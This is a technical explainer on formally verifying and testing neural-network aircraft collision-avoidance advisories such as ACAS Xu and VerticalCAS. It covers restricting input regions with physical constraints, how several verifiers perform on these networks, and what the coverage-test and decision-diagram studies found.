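Verification is often hardest along a decision boundary, where two advisories have almost the same score. Loose bounds cannot show which score is lower, so the verifier keeps splitting the region until the boxes are very small. If an exclusion leaves the boundary inside the region, the verifier still has to do most of the work. There is no particular reason to expect an exclusion based on physics to remove the boundary, because the laws of motion do not determine where the network's scores are close.

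Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen's program Relusplitter rewrites a network to have more undecided neurons without changing the function it computes. This makes the same property harder to prove over the same region. In the 2026 competition, PyRAT solved all 186 ordinary ACAS Xu queries but 94 of the 120 in the Relusplitter set, which mixes original and rewritten networks from ACAS Xu and image recognition.

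Irregularly shaped regions add queries when the verifier accepts only boxes. In the network that Liu and colleagues studied, for example, the possible pairs of distances fill only the triangle $d_v \le d_i$, which is half of a square. Ten vertical rectangles of equal width can cover this triangle while taking up 55% of the square, so the engineer removes 45% of the area but has to run ten queries instead of one. Cutting a small box out of the middle of a five-input region can leave ten boxes to check.

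Excluding inputs can even make a query slower. A verifier can stop as soon as it finds one counterexample, whereas a proof has to cover the entire region. For φ₂, α,β-CROWN found a counterexample on each of 39 networks in about half a second or less. On the six networks where the property holds, each proof took 2.2 to 12.9 seconds. If engineers narrowed the region to leave out counterexamples that no flight can produce, many of the fast queries would probably become slower proofs. Verification would then take more computing time, but engineers would spend less time investigating false alarms.

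The exact edge of a region also matters. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples very slightly outside the input limits, to allow for rounding errors. Ladner and colleagues explain that this effectively enlarges the region, so one verifier can prove a property while another finds an accepted counterexample. In 2026 they required the input to lie exactly within the region. The same problem could arise in any restricted region if a real situation lies at its edge.

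### Discarding inputs that are already proved safe

Verifiers can also shrink the region themselves while they work. Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2025), in *Out of the Shadows*, start from the unsafe outputs and calculate which inputs could still lead to them. Their method, which is part of the verifier CORA, repeats four steps:

1. It calculates an over-approximation of the outputs and keeps track of how each output depends on the inputs.
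2. It translates the condition for an unsafe output into a condition on the inputs, with a margin for approximation errors.
3. It discards every input that fails this condition, because such an input cannot produce an unsafe output.
4. It calculates new, tighter bounds for the remaining inputs.

In a simplified version of their example, an output equals $1 + (a - b)/2$, where $a$ and $b$ lie between −1 and 1, and any value of 1.5 or more is unsafe. Only inputs with $a - b \ge 1$ can be unsafe. These fill one eighth of the input square, so the verifier can discard the other seven eighths after a single calculation.

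On the ACAS Xu queries, this refinement reduced the average number of subproblems from 1,611 to 652, but the average time rose slightly, from 0.7 to 0.8 seconds, because each round of calculation took longer. Koller and colleagues explain that networks with only four or five inputs are already fast to verify by simple splitting. The refinement did cut the longest run from 32.5 to 15.1 seconds. It helped much more on networks with hundreds of inputs. For one set that predicts the remaining life of aircraft components, the average time fell from 8.6 to 0.1 seconds.

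On ACAS Xu, choosing splits well made a larger difference than the refinement did. Koller and colleagues compared two rules for choosing the next split, both with the refinement. The first is based on how strongly the network's output reacts to a change at the centre of the region, and the second on how much each input or neuron contributes to the width of the output bounds. For the same region, the second rule needed 620 subproblems on average and took 0.8 seconds, compared with 8,581 subproblems and 1.8 seconds for the first.

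Hjort and Rezine change the direction of the cuts. Ordinary input splitting divides the range of one input at a time, which works badly for their network that outputs the larger of $x$ and $y$. In the corner where both are close to 1, a square of side $s$ has an interval bound of $1 + s$, so the bound stays above 1 however small the squares become. Their program, DCut, picks an undecided neuron and cuts the region along a hyperplane (a flat surface at any angle to the input axes) so that the neuron is decided on each side. For this network, the cut runs along the diagonal $y = x$, and the output is $y$ on one side and $x$ on the other. Both are at most 1, so two pieces are enough.

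In larger networks, DCut may have only approximate bounds for the chosen neuron. It then creates up to three pieces: one where the neuron is certainly on, one where it is certainly off, and one where it could be either. It finds the limits of each piece with linear programming, a method for optimising under linear constraints.

Hjort and Rezine compared DCut on the ACAS Xu networks with ReluVal, an older verifier that splits one input at a time. DCut needed fewer subproblems in 93.5% of the queries. For one φ₁ query it had to verify 17,532, compared with 621,592 for ReluVal, and for one φ₃ query it had to verify 64, compared with 33,000. But DCut was faster in only 11.6% of the queries, because its linear programming is slower than ReluVal's interval calculations. The number of subproblems is therefore a poor measure of time when one method spends much longer on each. The test does not show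 how DCut compares with the current leading verifiers. Hjort and Rezine suggest investigating whether DCut can be built into some of them, such as α,β-CROWN.

Kaulen and colleagues describe a related addition to α,β-CROWN called Clip-and-Verify, which removes parts of a subproblem that the verifier has already proved safe. Its developers say it cut both problem size and running time by more than half on a set of stability proofs for neural network controllers.

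None of these methods requires knowledge of aircraft. They stop examining an input only after proving that the network's output there is safe, so the final result still covers the whole region the engineer specified. Koller and colleagues prove that the region left by their refinement contains a counterexample exactly when the original region does. By contrast, excluding an input as unrealistic removes it without any proof about the network's output, so the exclusion needs a different justification.

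DCut cuts the region along the line $y = x$ and has to verify the triangle on each side. If $x$ and $y$ were the distances $d_i$ and $d_v$, an engineer could drop the triangle where $y$ is larger without running the network, because those inputs are physically impossible. The neuron that computes $y - x$ would then be off throughout the remaining region, and the verifier would not need to split.

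The two approaches also have different effects on false alarms. The networks actually violate φ₂ on the counterexample inputs, so no method that discards only safe inputs can remove them.

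## How do the laws of motion limit the inputs?

An aircraft's altitude changes at its vertical rate, which changes only as fast as the pilot can accelerate the aircraft up or down. If two aircraft are 1,200 ft apart vertically and will pass each other in three seconds, they will not collide, whatever the network advises. Limits like this one connect several inputs, so they exclude parts of the input box that a minimum or maximum on a single input could not.

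Stefani and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) derived such limits for VerticalCAS in 2026. They wanted a way to show that a set of test scenarios covers every relevant combination of inputs, which European guidance on machine learning in aviation calls for. They measured test coverage and did not prove anything about a network. An engineer could use the same reduced list of combinations as the input region for a proof, but each exclusion would then have to meet a stricter standard.

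### Dividing the box into combinations

The method has five steps:

1. **Grouping.** Engineers merge inputs that describe similar conditions, such as the type and the intensity of precipitation, after checking that the merger hides no safety-relevant difference.
2. **Dependency analysis.** They sort the relations between inputs into those that follow exactly from physics and those that they can only estimate from data, for example with copulas.
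3. **Constraints.** They turn the exact relations into rules that exclude combinations. Estimated relations can exclude only improbable ones.
4. **Binning.** They divide the range of each input into intervals, ideally narrower where the situation is more critical.
5. **Coverage test.** They count how many of the remaining combinations of intervals contain at least one data point from an executed scenario, and write new scenarios for the rest.

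VerticalCAS has only five inputs, so Stefani and colleagues skipped the grouping. They also treated all values as equally critical, which gave bins of equal width:

| Input | Range | Bin width | Bins | Bins after simplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| relative altitude of the intruder, h | −1,500 to 1,500 ft | 30 ft | 100 | 100 |
| vertical rate of the ownship | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 200 ft/min | 32 | 32 |
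| vertical rate of the intruder | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 200 ft/min | 32 | 1 |
| time to closest approach, τ | 0 to 60 s | 1 s | 60 | 60 |
| previous advisory | nine advisories | – | 9 | 1 |

Multiplying the bins gives 55,296,000 combinations. Collapsing the last column's two variables to one bin each leaves 192,000, a cut of 99.7%.

Almost all of the reduction therefore comes from ignoring two inputs, not from excluding unrealistic situations. One is the intruder's vertical rate. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* explains that only the ownship manoeuvred in the experiments that supplied the data, so the simulated intruders did not climb or descend as real ones do. Ignoring the other input, the previous advisory, matters even more because it determines which of the nine VerticalCAS networks runs. Without it, a single data point from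 one network marks a combination of the remaining inputs as covered for all nine.

In a proof, an engineer could still merge the bins for the intruder's vertical rate, but this would produce fewer, harder queries, because each would have to allow every rate from −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min. The verifier would also have to check all nine networks. Neither simplification reduces the set of real situations.

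### How far apart is too far to collide?

The two exclusions that use the laws of motion reduce the 192,000 combinations by 60%, to 76,416. One of them limits relative altitude.

Suppose the aircraft are at their closest horizontally in τ seconds. A near mid-air collision at that moment requires a vertical separation of less than 100 ft. If the altitude difference can shrink by at most r feet per second, it can shrink by at most rτ before then. An intruder more than 100 + rτ feet above or below the ownship is therefore still at least 100 ft away when they pass. Because the bins stop at 1,500 ft, the limit is

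$$h_{\max}(\tau) = \min(1500,\; 100 + r\tau)\ \text{ft}.$$

Here r has to be the highest possible closing rate, not the current one, because the next advisory may change how fast the aircraft are closing. If the ownship climbs or descends at 3,200 ft/min and the intruder flies level, r is 53.3 ft/s. The limit is then 633 ft at τ = 10 s. It reaches the full 1,500 ft at about 26 s and excludes nothing at larger values of τ.

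The limit excludes 20.4% of the combinations of altitude and time, according to a simple area calculation that is not part of the study. Plotted against each other, altitude and time form a rectangle of 3,000 ft by 60 s. The limit cuts off two triangles, one above the ownship and one below, each 1,400 ft high and 26.25 s wide.

The result depends heavily on the assumed rates. If the intruder may also climb or descend at 3,200 ft/min, the limit reaches 1,500 ft at about 13 s and the saving halves. The original VerticalCAS input box allows 6,000 ft/min for each aircraft, and *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* gives 10,000 ft/min as the design maximum in the ACAS Xa standard. The same calculation for these rates gives:

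| Assumption | Highest closing rate | Limit reaches 1,500 ft at | Share excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| ownship up to 3,200 ft/min, intruder level | 53 ft/s | 26 s | 20% |
| both up to 3,200 ft/min | 107 ft/s | 13 s | 10% |
| both up to 6,000 ft/min | 200 ft/s | 7 s | 5% |
| both up to 10,000 ft/min | 333 ft/s | 4 s | 3% |

The percentage excluded depends just as much on the size of the box. The original VerticalCAS box extends to 8,000 ft above and below and to 40 seconds. The limit would exclude 49% of its altitude–time combinations even with both aircraft climbing or descending at 6,000 ft/min, because so much of the box consists of intruders that are far above or below with little time left.

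The altitude limit is almost suitable for a proof because it is meant to exclude only states that are safe under every advisory, but it needs two corrections.

The altitude limit can exclude states that become dangerous after the closest approach. Julian and Kochenderfer point out that the intruder may be flying in the same direction and at the same speed as the ownship, so the aircraft stay horizontally close and must remain vertically separated indefinitely. For example, if a level intruder is 500 ft above the ownship and τ = 5 s, the limit is 367 ft and the state is excluded. But if the aircraft then stay within 500 ft of each other horizontally for another five seconds, an ownship climbing at 3,200 ft/min climbs 533 ft in the ten seconds and passes through the intruder's altitude. Replacing τ with τ + T solves this, where T is the longest time the aircraft can remain horizontally close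 after the closest approach. For two aircraft that meet at a relative speed of 500 ft/s, T is about a second and the limit rises by only 53 ft. If the aircraft fly side by side, T has no upper bound, so the altitude limit cannot exclude any states.

The other repair concerns the edges of the bins. Stefani and colleagues probably counted an altitude–time cell as relevant when its centre lies within the limit, since that rule keeps 4,776 of the 6,000 cells, exactly the published total (see below). The rule drops some cells that the line passes through. For example, the cell from 120 to 150 ft and from 0 to 1 s has its centre just outside the limit, but it contains the state with an altitude difference of 125 ft and 0.9 seconds left. At 53.3 ft/s, the separation in that state can fall to 77 ft. This hardly matters for test planning, but a proof would have to keep every cell that overlaps the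 permitted area, which adds 68 cells, about 1% of the total.

### Aircraft that are moving apart

The larger of the two exclusions removes every combination in which the aircraft are diverging vertically, with the intruder above and the ownship descending, or the intruder below and the ownship climbing. Because the study treats the intruder as level, this rules out 16 of the 32 vertical-rate bins at every altitude. The 4,776 cells left after the altitude limit, times the 16 remaining rate bins, give 76,416 combinations. The altitude limit accounts for about 20 percentage points of the 60% reduction, and the divergence rule for about 40.

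Stefani and colleagues class encounters as non-critical if the aircraft are diverging. This rule is reasonable because test effort is limited, and it makes sense to spend it on encounters in which a conflict is developing. The altitude difference and the vertical rates alone determine whether the aircraft are converging, so nobody has to estimate a probability. The researchers also say that the case study is meant more to demonstrate the process than to establish particular numbers.

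At close range, a wrong advisory can turn the ownship back towards the intruder in only a few seconds. Suppose the intruder is in level flight 150 ft above the ownship, which is descending at 300 ft/min (5 ft/s). The network wrongly advises a climb at 1,500 ft/min, and the pilot immediately accelerates upwards at 8.33 ft/s², which is about a quarter of a g and the weakest response in the VerticalCAS model.

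- For the first 0.6 seconds the ownship is still descending, and the separation grows to 151.5 ft.
- After 3.6 seconds the ownship reaches 1,500 ft/min, or 25 ft/s. The separation is down to 114 ft.
- After about 4.2 seconds it falls below 100 ft.
- After about 8.2 seconds the ownship is level with the intruder, and it needs another four seconds to get 100 ft above it.

A near mid-air collision occurs if the aircraft pass each other horizontally between about 4 and 12 seconds after the advisory. With a 5-second pilot delay, the separation falls below 100 ft after about 10 seconds instead. The altitude limit would keep these states, so only the divergence rule removes them.

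The flight path in this example is a parabola while the ownship accelerates, followed by a straight line. Formal proofs about ACAS X use paths of the same shape. *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022) presents a method that automatically derives the safe region around such a path, whereas an earlier proof took hundreds of hours of human work. In *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021), an advisory counts as safe if every permitted way of following it keeps the ownship in a region where no near mid-air collision can happen. The advisory "climb" fails this test when the ownship is 150 ft below an intruder and descending, even though the aircraft are moving apart at the time of the advisory.

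A network might not give such bad advice in this exact state. But the VerticalCAS networks that DLR trained for *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* give a different advisory from the lookup table at about one grid point in 45, and according to the study, an incorrect advisory could send the pilot towards the intruder. Most of these differences may be harmless, but nobody can assume that all of them are.

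A defender of the rule could reply that the system can correct its advisory a second later. According to FAA slides, the system in use today reviews its advisory every second and can reverse its direction once. Its climb and descend commands are also for 1,500 ft/min. In the example, after one second the ownship is climbing at about 200 ft/min towards an intruder 151 ft above it. The aircraft are now converging, so the reduced list includes this state, and a network that behaves well there would reverse the advisory in time.

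That argument is stronger than divergence alone, but it depends on a sequence of decisions. Relying on it requires a proof that the network recovers from every converging state a bad advisory can lead to, accounting for the earlier advisory and the pilot's delay. Sometimes the network has no time for a second decision. For example, if the intruder is 103 ft above, the ownship is descending at 60 ft/min and one second remains, an immediate climb reduces the separation to 99.8 ft before the network runs again.

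The rule can also exclude dangerous encounters when the intruder's vertical rate is ignored. Suppose that the ownship is descending at 300 ft/min and an intruder above it is descending at 1,500 ft/min. The aircraft are closing at 1,200 ft/min. If the intruder is treated as level, they appear to be diverging, so the rule excludes the combination, even though the encounter would become dangerous if the network merely failed to respond.

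### What a sound version would save

Moving apart does buy some time, because the ownship has to stop and turn around before it can approach the intruder. A rule for a proof can take credit for that time without assuming good advice. Let $v$ be the ownship's current vertical rate towards the intruder (negative if it is moving away), $V$ its highest rate and $a$ its strongest acceleration. Once the ownship has had time to reach $V$, the most it can have closed in τ seconds is

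$$V\tau - \frac{(V-v)^2}{2a}.$$

The second term is the distance lost while speeding up, and it lowers the altitude limit by the same amount. With $V$ = 53.3 ft/s and the strongest acceleration in the VerticalCAS model, 16.2 ft/s², the limit drops by 105 ft for an ownship moving away at 300 ft/min and by 351 ft for one moving away at 3,200 ft/min.

In the example with the intruder 150 ft above, this version excludes the state if two seconds remain, because even the strongest climb would bring the ownship only 22 ft closer. It keeps the state if four seconds remain.

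Averaged over all altitudes, times and vertical rates in the study, the correction excludes another 3.5% of the combinations, compared with 40% for the divergence rule. Together, the correction and the altitude limit exclude about 24%, leaving roughly 146,000 of the 192,000 combinations. These figures are again a separate estimate, and they still assume that the intruder flies level and that the aircraft separate horizontally straight after passing. Under those assumptions, more than half of the published 60% exclusion does not follow from the laws of motion and depends on the network giving sensible advice.

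The divergence rule would save little computing time. Julian and Kochenderfer's VerticalCAS proof took 5.54 processor-hours for 52.5 million queries, or less than half a millisecond per query. At that speed, checking all 192,000 combinations for nine networks and nine advisories would take about 100 minutes, and the rule would save about 40 of them. Networks that also take the intruder's vertical rate as an input would need far more queries, so the rule would save more time. Even then, checking the diverging states may take less work than justifying their exclusion.

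Excluding inputs saves more effort in testing than in formal verification, because a simulated encounter takes much longer than a query on a tiny network and somebody has to design the missing scenarios. Sampling diverging encounters less densely would avoid much of this effort without leaving half of the vertical rates untested. The method of Stefani and colleagues also allows sparser sampling for less critical combinations.

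### What the coverage test found

The data for the coverage test came from earlier simulations, which were not designed to achieve complete coverage. Each began about 55 seconds before the closest approach on a randomised path, and the ownship started to follow the system's advisories automatically at about 30 seconds. The simulations produced 1.97 million rows of VerticalCAS states, but these covered only 6,455 of the 192,000 combinations (3.36%) because most rows were similar. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* reports that most altitude differences were within 500 ft.

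Coverage was even lower in the reduced space, at 2.62%, or about 2,000 combinations. The constraints removed more than two thirds of the combinations that the simulations had visited, probably because a successful avoidance manoeuvre makes the aircraft move apart, so they spend much of a successful encounter in states that the divergence rule discards.

The test also lists the missing combinations, which engineers can convert into new scenarios until coverage reaches 100%. Stefani and colleagues caution that even full coverage could miss faults. They cite a software-testing model in which a fault shows up only if the faulty part runs, the run corrupts the program's internal state, and the corruption reaches the output. Visiting a combination meets the first condition but doesn't guarantee the other two. One data point also leaves the rest of its bin untested, and each bin here spans 30 ft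 of altitude, 200 ft/min of vertical rate and one second.

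## How are relations between inputs expressed so that a verifier can use them?

The altitude limit for VerticalCAS is a straight line. If the aircraft can close at up to 53.3 ft/s, the limit keeps every state with $|h| \le 100 + 53.3\,\tau$. The correction for aircraft that are moving apart contains the square of the vertical rate, so it produces a curved limit. An engineer can give the first limit directly to some verifiers, but usually has to approximate or rewrite the second.

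### What a query can contain

Many verifiers read queries in a language called VNN-LIB. A query lists conditions on the network's inputs and outputs, and the verifier looks for an input that meets all of them at once. The conditions on the outputs describe a wrong answer, so any input that meets the whole list is a counterexample. To restrict the inputs, the engineer adds another condition to the list. In the network that Liu and colleagues studied, the ownship's distance from its route, $d_v$, cannot exceed its distance from its starting point, $d_i$. This takes one line:

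`(assert (<= X[1] X[2]))`

Here `X[1]` is $d_v$ and `X[2]` is $d_i$. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) defines the current version of the language, which has comparisons, "and", "or", addition, subtraction and multiplication, but no sine or cosine. A verifier may not accept every relation that the language can express. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) describes the earlier version as a language for linear arithmetic, and according to Teuber and colleagues, nnenum and Marabou accept only linear conditions.

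| Form of restriction | Example | What can use it |
|---|---|---|
| separate ranges | $0 \le d_i \le 0.5$ | practically every verifier |
| linear inequality | $d_v \le d_i$ | Marabou, nnenum and some others |
| curved relation | $d_v = d_i \sin\beta_g$ | few verifiers, usually after rewriting |
| list of grid points | directions in steps of 9° | any program that can run the network |

Marabou searches with linear programming, so a linear relation is one more constraint. A verifier that works with boxes can use the relation to trim them. At first, $d_v \le d_i$ trims nothing, because the smallest box around the triangle is the whole square. But once the verifier splits the square at $d_i = 0.5$, it can discard the upper half of the left-hand piece, where $d_v$ exceeds $d_i$. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) trims boxes this way using linear conditions that arise during the verifier's calculations,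 such as a neuron being off.

If a verifier accepts only boxes as input regions, the engineer can express the relation as a condition on the outputs instead. Kaulen and colleagues describe a benchmark for a taxiing aircraft in which an added connection copies the network's inputs to its outputs, because the permitted output depends on the input. With such a connection, $d_v \le d_i$ becomes a condition on two outputs. This removes the false alarms, but the verifier may still spend time on the impossible half of the square.

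Equations are riskier than inequalities because rounding in the software can move a realistic pair of distances slightly off the line $d_v = 0.5\,d_i$, and a query that requires exact equality would exclude that pair. Allowing a narrow band around the line avoids this.

### A flight-tested network with eight inputs

Liu, Cofer and Osipychev, of Collins Aerospace and Boeing, had to handle a curved relation in their 2023 case study. Their network had already flown in a controlled experiment with two small aircraft. Its developers had trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a network tries actions in a simulator and learns from rewards and penalties. They penalized it for coming within 2,000 m of the intruder and rewarded it for returning to the planned route. The simulated aircraft performed like a Cessna 208 Caravan, and the intruder kept a constant course and speed.

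| Input | Meaning | Scaled range |
|---|---|---|
| $d$ | distance to the intruder | 0 to 1 |
| $d_v$ | distance from the planned route | 0 to 1 |
| $d_i$ | distance from the starting point | 0 to 1 |
| $v_r$ | intruder's speed divided by the ownship's, minus 1 | −0.3 to 0.4 |
| $\beta_i$ | angle to the intruder | −1 to 1 |
| $\psi_r$ | intruder's heading relative to the ownship's | −1 to 1 |
| $\beta_g$ | angle to the goal | −1 to 1 |
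| $\beta_v$ | direction of the route relative to the ownship's heading | −1 to 1 |

The network has two hidden layers of 64 ReLU neurons and one output, the turn rate. A final tanh function keeps the output between −1 and 1, and the software scales it to a turn of up to 3° per second left or right.

Marabou could not handle tanh at the time, so Liu and colleagues removed it and converted the output limits to limits on the value before tanh. The two sets of limits are equivalent because tanh always increases. For example, a turn rate above 1.5° per second corresponds to a value above 0.549 before tanh.

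The relation $d_v = d_i \sin\beta_g$ was harder to convert. To make the relation linear, Liu and colleagues had to fix $\beta_g$ in each query. At 30°, for example, the relation becomes $d_v = 0.5\,d_i$.

The relation also depends on the software measuring $\beta_g$ as the angle at the starting point between the route and the line to the ownship. If the software measured the angle from the ownship's nose instead, an aircraft on its route but pointing 30° away from the goal would have $d_v = 0$, but the formula would give half of $d_i$, so the constraint would exclude a real state.

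### Why only six degrees of heading remained

Liu and colleagues did not analyse whole flights, only single decisions at the 2,000 m limit. If the ownship turns by $\omega$ degrees in a one-second step, the distance changes at the rate

$$\dot d = v_{int}\cos(\beta_i - \psi_r) - v_{own}\cos(\beta_i - \omega).$$

The first term is the speed at which the intruder moves away along the line between the aircraft, and the second is the speed at which the ownship moves towards it. If both aircraft fly at the same speed, the distance shrinks when $\cos(\beta_i - \psi_r)$ is smaller than $\cos(\beta_i - \omega)$. Between 0° and 180°, a smaller cosine means a larger angle, so the condition becomes $\beta_i - \psi_r > \beta_i - \omega$, or simply

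$$\omega > \psi_r.$$

The result contains no cosines, so Marabou can check it. Since $\omega$ stays between −3° and 3°, the network's output matters only when the relative heading is also in this range, which covers 6 of the 360 degrees.

This exclusion is correct for the next second but not for the rest of the encounter. If the relative heading is −10°, the distance will shrink at first whatever the network does. But a continuous left turn raises the relative heading by 3° each second, so after four seconds it is 2° and the distance starts to grow. A right turn would keep the aircraft converging. The network therefore still influences how close the aircraft get, and its earlier decisions may have led to the bad heading. Liu and colleagues suggest working backwards from such states to the last moment at which the network could have turned away.

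The equal-speed assumption matters too, because the network accepts intruders up to 30% slower or 40% faster than the ownship. Suppose the ownship flies at 70 m/s and the intruder at 50 m/s, 75° to the right, with a relative heading of 5°. The equal-speed rule would drop this state because at equal speeds the distance would grow whatever the network does. At the actual speeds, the distance shrinks at 4.5 m/s after a 3° right turn and grows at 2.5 m/s after a 3° left turn, so the network's decision does matter.

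### What the case study found

Liu and colleagues sampled intruder angles between 0° and 180° and found at least one input at each sampled angle that led to a separation violation. In each case, the network output a turn that brought the aircraft within 2,000 m of each other when another turn would have prevented it. This does not show that a flight would reach these inputs or that the aircraft would collide.

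The angles between the samples remain unchecked. This gap is avoidable for the intruder angle. Since $\omega > \psi_r$ does not contain $\beta_i$, one query could cover every angle from 3° to 177°. Intruders on the left would need a separate check, because a trained network does not necessarily treat left and right alike.

Liu and colleagues also tested how sensitive the network was to small errors by checking how far each of five chosen inputs could move before the turn changed direction. For one of them, a change of 0.02 in the scaled values, or 3.6° for an angle, was enough to change a strong left turn into a right turn.

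Finally, they checked six encounters with an expected response:

| Encounter | Expected response |
|---|---|
| head-on | turn |
| intruder approaches from behind | turn |
| side by side, same direction | do not turn towards the intruder |
| side by side, opposite directions | do not turn towards the intruder |
| intruder close, approaching from the right | turn left |
| intruder far away | no strong turn |

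The analysis has gaps, but it showed that the network, which had already been used in flight, could violate the expectation in five of the six situations. Liu and colleagues think the training simulations rarely reached these situations, and propose adding the counterexamples to the training data.

### What a linear over-approximation costs

An engineer can avoid fixing $\beta_g$ by dividing its range into slices. Between 30° and 40°, the sine lies between 0.500 and 0.643, so every real pair satisfies

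$$0.500\,d_i \le d_v \le 0.643\,d_i.$$

Marabou accepts both inequalities, and the query covers the whole slice, but the region also contains impossible combinations, such as an angle of 31° with $d_v = 0.64\,d_i$. Narrower slices admit fewer of them. By a simple volume calculation that is not part of the study, dividing the range from 0° to 90° into $n$ equal slices shrinks the region to $1/n$ of what $d_v \le d_i$ alone would keep, which is 11% for nine slices and about 1% for 90.

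The engineer can check whether a counterexample is real by substituting its values into the exact relation. If the values don't satisfy the relation, the engineer still has to search the rest of the slice, because the verifier stops at the first counterexample it finds. Teuber and colleagues automate this filtering for relations made of sums and products.

Julian and colleagues measured the effect of such approximations on VerticalCAS. The safety of an advisory depends on a curved flight path, which they replaced with straight segments. For an acceleration $a$ and a segment of $\Delta\tau$ seconds, the largest gap between the parabolic path and the straight segment is $a\,\Delta\tau^2/8$. At 10.7 ft/s², the gap is about 5 ft for a 2-second segment and 0.02 ft for a 0.125-second segment.

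They compared five segment lengths between these two, with the lines on either side of the curve, and found 1,476 counterexamples each time. They suggest that most counterexamples lie along parts of the boundary that are already straight. But these networks had many faults. If a network were close to passing, a 5 ft strip could still lead to a false alarm instead of a proof.

Dividing the other inputs took more work than approximating the curve. The flight path also depends on the ownship's vertical rate, so Julian and colleagues divided that rate into 100 ranges of 2 ft/s and assumed the worst value in each. They also divided time into slices, and the main study needed 42,032 queries and 11 hours on nine processor threads.

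### Calculating the relation inside the network

The engineer can also remove $d_v$ from the free inputs by adding a first stage that calculates it from $d_i$ and $\beta_g$ and passes the result to the original network. The verifier then varies seven inputs instead of eight, and every combination satisfies the relation. If sensors can add an error, a small extra input can represent it.

Kaulen and colleagues describe a power-grid benchmark built in a similar way. Its proposers put sines and cosines inside the network because VNN-LIB could not express them, so the verifier must be able to handle these functions. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) lists tanh among the supported functions, so the 2023 workaround for it is no longer necessary. Marabou can also bound products of two variables, but its list does not include sine.

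The verifier α,β-CROWN can handle both. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (2024) explains the method, which encloses each curved function between straight lines and splits its range where the enclosure is too loose. This is still a linear over-approximation, but the verifier automatically refines it where needed.

### Rounding the inputs and checking every one

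Verification can avoid approximation altogether if a network has few input variables. Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, add a stage that rounds each variable to the nearest value on a grid. The network can then receive only a finite number of input combinations, so a program can run it on all of them.

The original ACAS Xu training data was unavailable for regulatory reasons, so Jia and Rinard trained two networks on tables from a modified HorizontalCAS. Their grid has 32 distances, 41 directions, 41 relative headings and four speeds for each aircraft, which gives 860,672 combinations. The larger network has seven hidden layers of 100 neurons, and running it on every combination took 0.87 seconds on one processor core. The verifier ReluVal took 171 seconds to check property φ₉ alone on the unrounded network.

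Any relation is easy to apply on a grid, whether it is linear, curved or defined by a table, because the program can test it point by point. But checking only the grid points inside a region can miss inputs near its edge. For φ₉, Jia and Rinard checked the 60 grid points inside the input region, which covers directions from −0.4 to −0.14 rad. A direction of −0.395 rad is inside this region but rounds to −0.471, which is outside it. Under their own definition, the check must include every grid point that an input in the region can round to, which makes 90 points. The other 30 would take almost no time to check, but without them the proof does not cover the whole region.

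Enumeration also avoids a mismatch in arithmetic. Many verifiers model the network with exact real numbers, but the network runs in floating-point arithmetic, which has rounding errors. Roy and colleagues now require anyone who writes a query to permit this mismatch explicitly. Jia and Rinard can run the same program that the aircraft will use, so their result accounts for its rounding errors.

The method has two main drawbacks. First, the aircraft must also use the rounded inputs, and on this grid rounding can change a direction by 4.5° and a speed by 25 ft/s. The aircraft's actual motion is still continuous, so a closed-loop proof needs more than a check of every grid point. Second, the grid grows quickly with the number of inputs. At the speed of Jia and Rinard's smaller network, checking eight inputs with 41 values each would take about 41 days on one core. If the software calculated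 one of the eight from the rounded values of two others, as it could with $d_v$, the check would take about one day.

### Decision diagrams for the ACAS Xu tables

*Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea of a finite grid to the tables themselves. ACAS Xu has one table for each of the five previous advisories, and each table has almost 90 million states and takes 944 MB. A binary decision diagram replaces a table with a sequence of yes-or-no questions about the state. Where two sequences would continue identically, the diagram stores the continuation only once. Neighbouring states often have the same advisory, so each diagram takes only 1.8 to 2.8 MB, and it gives exactly the table's advisory at every grid point.

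A diagram can also represent an input region. To check a property, the program combines the diagram of the region with the diagram of all states that have a forbidden advisory. If no state belongs to both, the property holds. Otherwise, each shared state is a counterexample.

Boniol and colleagues demonstrate a relation between inputs with a new property. If the intruder is behind the ownship on a similar heading, at least 8,500 ft away and no faster than the ownship, the advisory must be "clear of conflict". The property holds for all five tables. Separate speed ranges cannot express the speed condition, because the intruder's limit changes with the ownship's speed. Boniol and colleagues present the ability to express such relations as an advantage over neural network verification, which typically gives each input a fixed range. But $v_{int} \le v_{own}$ is linear, so Marabou could also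 apply it to a network. The diagrams have a clearer advantage for curved relations, although a complicated relation may need a large diagram.

The diagrams store only the chosen advisory, not the five scores. ACAS Xu combines scores when it avoids several intruders at once, so the diagrams cannot replace the tables in those encounters.

### When the reference fails the test

Boniol and colleagues also checked the ten standard properties on the tables. Four of the properties failed on at least one table, and the counterexamples also held on the original tables.

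| Property | Fails if the previous advisory was | What the standard test checks |
|---|---|---|
| φ₁ | COC, strong left or strong right | COC score at most 1,500 |
| φ₂ | COC, strong left or strong right | COC not the worst score, after a turn |
| φ₅ | weak right or strong right | strong right advised, after COC |
| φ₇ | weak left or weak right | no strong turn, after COC |

The first two properties concern scores, which the diagrams do not contain, so Boniol and colleagues must have found these failures by testing a different condition, possibly that the table advises COC. Genin and colleagues summarise a property of this kind as "do not alert" for a distant and much slower intruder, which is stricter than a limit on the COC score. *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) uses the limit of 1,500 and reports a proof for every network to which φ₁ applies.

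The standard test of φ₅ and φ₇ uses only a network whose previous advisory was COC, and the COC table satisfies both properties. Failures appear when they are extended to other previous advisories. A rule that seems obvious for a new encounter may be wrong when the ownship is already turning.

Sometimes the table passes and the network fails, as in the standard tests of φ₇ and φ₈. Boniol and colleagues also compared five of the networks with the tables. The advisories matched at 92% to 99% of the points where the table's advisory is COC, but at only 57% to 70% of the other points. Some of this difference may arise because the tables are a different version, with ten values of τ instead of the networks' nine.

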